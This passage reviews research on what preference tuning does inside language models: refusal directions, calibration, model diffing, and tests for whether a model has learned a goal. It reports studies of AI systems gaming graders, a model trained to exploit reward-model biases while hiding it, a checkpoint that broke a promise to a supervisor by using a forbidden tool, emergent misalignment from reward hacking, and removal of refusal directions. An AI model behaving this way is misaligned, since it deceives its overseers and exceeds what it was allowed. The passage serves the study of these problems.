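In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals, and adding it made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. The direction worked even when it came from the chat models' activations, so chat tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had.

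As with the lighthouse stories, a slight preference could be enough to cause this. If every harmful request were like the average one, then at β = 0.1, graders who chose a refusal only 56% of the time could account for the rise from 48% to 90%.

LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, fits the pattern less well. Its base version refused about half the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction did not stop the refusals. Adding the direction from its own activations often made it reply that it didn't understand the request, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. The newer base models' pretraining data may have included chatbot refusals, in which case those models had already learned part of what chat tuning teaches.

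*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal directions of the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had little in common. Removing the tuned model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the tuned model only cut them to 95%.

This is compatible with the results for Qwen and Gemma. Kissane and colleagues showed that a chat model's refusal direction can work in a base model, whereas Du and colleagues tested whether a base model's direction works in a tuned one. A base model that seldom refuses may give a poor estimate of the direction, even if it has a usable refusal mechanism. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%.

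### Knowledge, truthfulness and confidence

Du and colleagues also examined changes closer to calibration. To find where a model uses a fact, they paired a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", with a true one about Paris. They copied activations from the true statement into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each copy moved the model towards calling the false statement true. Maps of these effects for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

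The direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. On six datasets, Du and colleagues used a classifier built from the base model's activations to label statements as true or false from the tuned model's activations. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of a classifier built from the tuned model's own activations.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that tuned models keep most of the information needed for a calibrated estimate. The evidence from truthfulness is indirect, though, because judging someone else's statement is a different task from estimating whether one's own answer is right.

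Entropy neurons are a plausible source of the overconfidence of tuned models. These last-layer neurons have large output weights but barely favour any token over another. They act through the final normalization step, scaling all the logits together, much as a change of temperature does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that suppressing one such neuron in GPT-2 Small cut the entropy of its predictions on repeated text by up to 70%. Training might have changed how these neurons work, since a single temperature corrects much of the overconfidence.

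Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and tuned models, with similar weights, and concluded that the neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Similar weights don't rule them out, because the neurons could still be more or less active if tuning changed the layers before them. A better test would be to copy the base model's activations for these neurons into the tuned model and see whether its calibration improves.

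Stated confidence may depend on other parts of the network. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence statements to circuits, or sets of connected components, that were largely the same across datasets. Intervening on a small number of these components substantially improved calibration, which is good evidence that they help cause the overconfidence. This result doesn't show when the circuits formed. As with refusal, preference optimization may have strengthened circuits that the SFT model already had. Repeating the search at each training stage would test this.

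### Comparing SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same base on identical mathematics data, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the SFT model and few specific to the reinforcement learning model. This fits the argument in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers keeps it close to where it started. However, these crosscoders used the kind of penalty that causes complete shrinkage, so some of the SFT features that appear new may be base-model features that SFT strengthened.

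Shi and colleagues also report that the distinctive features stabilized early during SFT but kept changing during reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder for each saved model, and they note that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, so the result depends on how well they matched the features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids this problem by training one sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the later versions, then freezing it.

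To test causation, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they identified 50 features that were more active after training. Setting these to zero made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Strengthening them in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% correctly. But the base model had failed all these questions, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score, and guessing among four options would get 25% right. Equally strong changes to randomly chosen features would be a useful control.

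Any difference between a base model and a single tuned model includes the effects of chance during training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by repeating each kind of training on Qwen3-1.7B several times. They recorded which features in one layer tended to be active together with which features in a later layer, kept the 10,000 strongest links for each model and compared the sets. In the table, a distance of 0 means two models have the same links, and 1 means they have none in common.

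| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only SFT moved the model clearly further from its base than two runs were from each other. DPO was borderline at all three training lengths tested. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as proof that there was none, because the model had improved at its task. Building the links on a different type of GPU shifted the distances about as much as changing the seed did.

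Even a large effect takes many runs to establish. If the base model were no different from another run, it could still be the odd one out when compared with k runs, with probability up to 1/(k + 1). Four SFT runs therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2 in this test, however far they are from the base. Chen and colleagues later made 20 runs, all of which passed, which lowered the bound to 1/21.

They also found that a changed link does not necessarily mean a changed mechanism. Features that stood out only in the SFT model's links affected its output, on average, about 12 times as much as random features. If SFT had created a new mechanism, these features should also matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to features that stood out only in the base model, but they mattered less at two of the three link counts tested.

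DPO may have had a small effect because its learning rate was ten times lower than that of SFT. A stage that takes smaller steps may change a model less, whatever its objective. Comparisons of released models have the same problem. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates of the models in an earlier comparison, and the median was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning and preference optimization.

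DPO had a more visible effect in Tülu 3, where Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.33 for the SFT stage and 0.20 for DPO. The final reinforcement-learning stage added 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the algorithm. These figures come from one run per stage, so we can't tell how much of each change would recur in another run.

### From a changed feature to a reward

Suppose we compared Tülu 3's SFT and DPO models and found a feature that is active when someone asks for a random number, and weakening it made the DPO model choose 7 less often. This would be good evidence that the feature contributes to the preference for 7, but it would not show that the reward favoured 7, because typicality bias, a few accidental labels or likelihood displacement could have strengthened the same feature. In the goblin case, comparing the models might have revealed a feature for mythical creatures, but not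 the Nerdy reward behind it.

Diffing may be more useful for testing whether several side effects have a common cause. If tuning acts mainly like a lower temperature, restoring the base model's activations in the components that scale the logits should both make the tuned model's random numbers more varied and improve its calibration. If restoring them fixes only one of these, a single sharpening mechanism is unlikely to explain both.

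An investigator could then apply the same diff to the control runs of DPO with randomly swapped labels. If the components change only with the real labels, something in the graders' choices probably caused the change.

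## Judging whether side effects show a learned goal

Even if an investigator traced a side effect to a particular reward and found the internal feature behind it, they would know only what training favoured, not whether the model has a learned goal. A model that always answers 7 when asked for a random number might be pursuing a goal, such as a high score from a grader, or it might just have a strong habit.

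### Reward can shape behaviour without becoming the aim

In a 2022 essay, an AI safety researcher argued that people too readily assume a model trained on a reward will come to pursue reward. PPO and similar algorithms use the reward only to update the parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to a high-scoring action. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, most of the computations behind that action concern rubbish and bins. Training can strengthen them without the robot representing the reward.

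Training selects the models that get the most reward, but those models may have learned to seek something that always accompanies reward. The selection therefore doesn't show that they seek reward itself, though this is a common argument. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the robot might equally learn to approach red objects. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

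The essay's author has since revised one step of the argument. A simple robot starts training with no concept of reward, so updates have no such concept to strengthen. But a language model learns about rewards and graders during pretraining, so some of its early answers may involve reasoning about how to score well, and reinforcement learning can make that reasoning more common.

### One reward can fit several goals

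In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as reaching the coin in every training level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the problem.

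In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards an unintended outcome. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They prompted a language model with ten dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate "6 + 2", it first asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

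Always saying 7 could be a goal or a habit. Shah and colleagues' definition covers both, because it requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that the model represents a goal internally. By that standard, always saying 7 is consistent with a goal of saying 7. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that no one could yet prove that the known examples involved learned goals.

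Langosco and colleagues' definition is more demanding. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left sum is over the rewards R that the agent might be pursuing, and the right sum is over "devices" d, which follow a fixed policy without pursuing a reward. The η terms are prior probabilities. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger.

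Reaching the same outcome by different actions is much better evidence of a goal than repeating one action. Suppose a model answers 7 to ten requests for a random number. An agent that pursues 7s would do this, but so would a device that always says 7, and another hundred requests would not distinguish them. Now suppose a game agent takes the rightmost of four exits in each of ten new levels, although reaching it requires different moves every time. An agent trying to go right would do this reliably, while a device whose moves led to a random exit would do it about once in a million attempts.

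In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for goals in 108 agents trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. Nothing in training had determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each object a single score and predicts choices from those scores, identified the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

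The agents also still valued features of their first object after training on the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. If language models behave similarly, a goal found after preference optimization may have come from an earlier stage of training.

Consistent preferences among numbers would, on their own, be weak evidence that a language model has a goal. If the model had a fixed logit for each number and used those logits to choose between any two, its choices would fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. Brown and Young's agents provide stronger evidence because they had to find a new route to the object they preferred.

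### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, accept that reward strengthens whatever produced it, and ask which motivations would benefit. They describe three kinds of model that could all get the highest possible reward in training:

- a model that seeks reward, or something closely tied to it
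- a "schemer", which has some long-term aim and performs well in training so that it can pursue the aim later
- a patchwork of narrower motives and habits, each of which earns reward in its own circumstances

A patchwork of habits does badly on a new kind of task if none of the habits suit it. A model that can work out what the grader rewards may do well immediately, so training on each new kind of task strengthens that ability, as in the toy model from *Physics of RL*.

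But Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that a patchwork could be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. This seems likely for ordinary preference training, which often relies on a single reward model. If that reward model gives higher scores to long answers and lower scores to hedged ones on almost every prompt, the tuned model can score well by habitually writing at length and not hedging, without reasoning about the grader. The argument for reward-seeking is stronger when training covers many tasks with different graders.

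Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward. Many models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying ways to cheat that would have scored well. And *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the account leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations.

### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

The strongest positive evidence comes from a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model then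 also exploited biases that this further training had left out.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO for the later training. The comparisons omitted five biases, but DPO made the model exploit both these and the ones included.

The held-out biases are much better evidence of a goal than the practised ones, because training on chocolate recipes would produce chocolate recipes whether the model acquired a goal or just a habit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with separate habits would show each held-out bias with probability 0.1, and a model that seeks a high score from reward models would show each with probability 0.7. If all five appear, the likelihood ratio in favor of the goal is 7⁵, or about 17,000.

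That figure holds only if the alternative is a set of separate habits. A single broad habit of doing whatever the documents described would also produce all five biases. This could realistically have happened in the replication, because Sheshadri and colleagues generated many of the high-scoring answers by having the model first write a plan to exploit biases from an "Oxford Study" that the documents described. DPO may have taught the model to apply those biases without giving it a goal.

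A further test used biases that were in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that a reward model liked a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In other versions, the report attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that seeks approval from reward models should use bullet points more often when the preference is a reward model's. In Marks and colleagues' model, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replication, it grew only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The original model is therefore better evidence of a goal than the replication.

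Poor generalization doesn't rule out a goal either. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with SFT on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the held-out biases less than it had before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and that SFT taught the model to copy those examples.

One internal feature was active both when the model exploited several very different biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending a film, and when it read the documents about those biases. This suggests a common mechanism, but the evidence is only correlational. A better test would be to weaken the feature and check whether all the biases became less common.

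Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent given the same challenge succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were crucial.

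An audit that finds no hidden goal is weak evidence that a model has none. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that those trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than those trained on synthetic documents.

These experiments show that a model can acquire a goal about its grader, and what such a goal might look like. But the researchers taught the model about the biases and trained it to exploit them, so the experiments don't show that ordinary preference training produces such a goal.

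### Opposing beliefs about the grader and the user

If a model chooses its answers to please a grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

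The researchers changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals. Some stated that OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test.

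Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because a model that then wrote more comprehensions might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after learning that EU law required them, because it concluded that the leadership would agree with the law.

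They therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed. Let p be how often the first copy uses a style that it believes the grader likes and the other authority dislikes, and let q be how often the second copy, which believes the reverse, uses the same style. Their measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

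A positive value means the model sides with the grader. If the other authority is the user, a model that serves users should have a negative value. Both copies were also given a lot of text about comprehensions, so greater familiarity with them should affect both equally and cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues tested three coding styles on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When two of these other authorities disagreed, earlier and later checkpoints differed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular, rather than about authorities in general.

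The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
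|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The method also detected the effect of training models to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

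This is good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would approve of. It doesn't show whether the grader's approval was an end in itself or a means to something else, and it comes from a single training run. That run aimed at capabilities, so the evidence also doesn't show that training on people's preferences has the same effect.

### A change of character instead of a goal

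Several side effects can have a common cause that isn't a goal. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over humans. These behaviours don't seem to serve any single goal.

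A simpler explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and that training on insecure code makes a malicious one more prominent. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found evidence for this inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify features associated with particular personas, including a "toxic" one. Strengthening this feature made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

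Cheating during reinforcement learning can have similar effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models rewarded for exploiting flawed coding tests became misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows a similar procedure with programming-contest problems and deliberately vulnerable tests. The models might have learned to seek the grader's approval or come to act like the kind of AI that cheats.

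Telling a model during training that cheating is allowed partly prevents the problem from spreading. This fits the character explanation, because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character. But Højmark and colleagues say it works because permission reduces the conflict between what developers ask for and what the grader rewards. That explanation also fits a model that is learning about its grader.

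Opposing beliefs about the grader's preferences can help separate the two explanations. A generally malicious character has no obvious reason to switch coding styles when those preferences change, so the o3 results favour sensitivity to the grader. But a character could also have a goal. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AIs that pursue reward at any cost, and training might lead a model to imitate one. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for studying personas describe behaviour without gathering evidence to distinguish between possible motives.

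The character explanation may also apply to ordinary preference training. An upbeat, self-assured assistant would hedge less and write pleasant poems without trying to achieve anything. OpenAI's goblins, gremlins and pigeons had an obvious common theme too, but the known cause was a reward for a playful personality. A shared theme is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than different actions that all lead to the same outcome.

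### Testing overconfidence, lost diversity and the preference for 7

Together, these cases suggest four criteria for attributing a goal to a model. The model should pursue the outcome by new means when the usual ones are unavailable. It should change its actions when its beliefs about how to achieve the outcome change. It should keep pursuing the outcome even when doing so has drawbacks. Finally, changing its internal representation of the outcome should change its behaviour to match. The table applies these criteria to the three side effects, with a dash where no study discussed below tests the criterion.

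| Criterion | Overconfidence | Lost diversity | Preference for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New means | – | Evidence against: requests for several answers produce variety | Evidence against: lists of numbers usually avoid repeats |
| Changed beliefs | – | – | Related evidence: one model chose a number to please a grader |
| Persistence when costly | – | – | Related evidence: models stay predictable in games, perhaps because they can't avoid it |
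| Causal internal evidence | For a mechanism, but not for a goal | – | – |

#### New means

A model that had learned a goal of producing 7s could repeat 7 when asked for a list. But when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers, every tuned model most often gave ten different ones. Similarly, a model with a goal of making its answers alike could repeat one joke when asked for five, yet such requests increase variety. It's also hard to see how a model could aim for similarity between separate conversations, since it normally can't see its other answers.

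A stricter test would assign a letter to each number and ask the model for a random letter. A model that pursues 7s should favour whichever letter stands for 7, even when the assignments change, but one that just has a habit of writing "7" should not.

#### Changed beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, using the number to please the grader.

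This is a single selected transcript, and it doesn't explain why other models prefer 7. Suppose documents saying graders like 3 made a model switch from 7 to 3. The model would evidently care what graders like, but its original preference for 7 could still have been a habit. To link that preference to a goal, an investigator would also need evidence that the model previously believed graders liked 7.

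The same method could test whether overconfidence shows a learned goal. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward hedged answers while users prefer plain ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Leng and colleagues' experiment doesn't answer this question, because they changed the reward and retrained the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This effect could come from a goal of convincing people, or from habits that happened to be convincing.

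#### Persistence when costly

The tuned models in West and Potts's games stayed predictable even though this lost them rounds. That would suggest a learned goal only if they could have played less predictably. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o couldn't choose A 70% of the time even when the prompt asked it to, so the models in the games may have been unable to randomize.

A fairer test would make it easy to choose another number, for example by offering points in the prompt for any number except 7. A model that immediately stopped choosing 7 would be unlikely to have a strong goal involving it, though it might be pursuing the points. A model that kept choosing 7 would need further testing, since it might not have understood the offer.

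#### Causal internal evidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* identified components that help cause inflated confidence, and changing them improved calibration. A habit would also depend on such components, so this result doesn't show that the model learned a goal. Evidence of a goal would require an internal representation of what the overconfidence is supposed to achieve, such as approval from a grader.

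Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. An investigator could repeat this steering while measuring the model's stated confidence and the random numbers it picks. If the steered model hedged more but still favoured 7, its stated confidence would probably depend partly on its prediction of what a grader would like, while its preference for 7 would look more like a habit.
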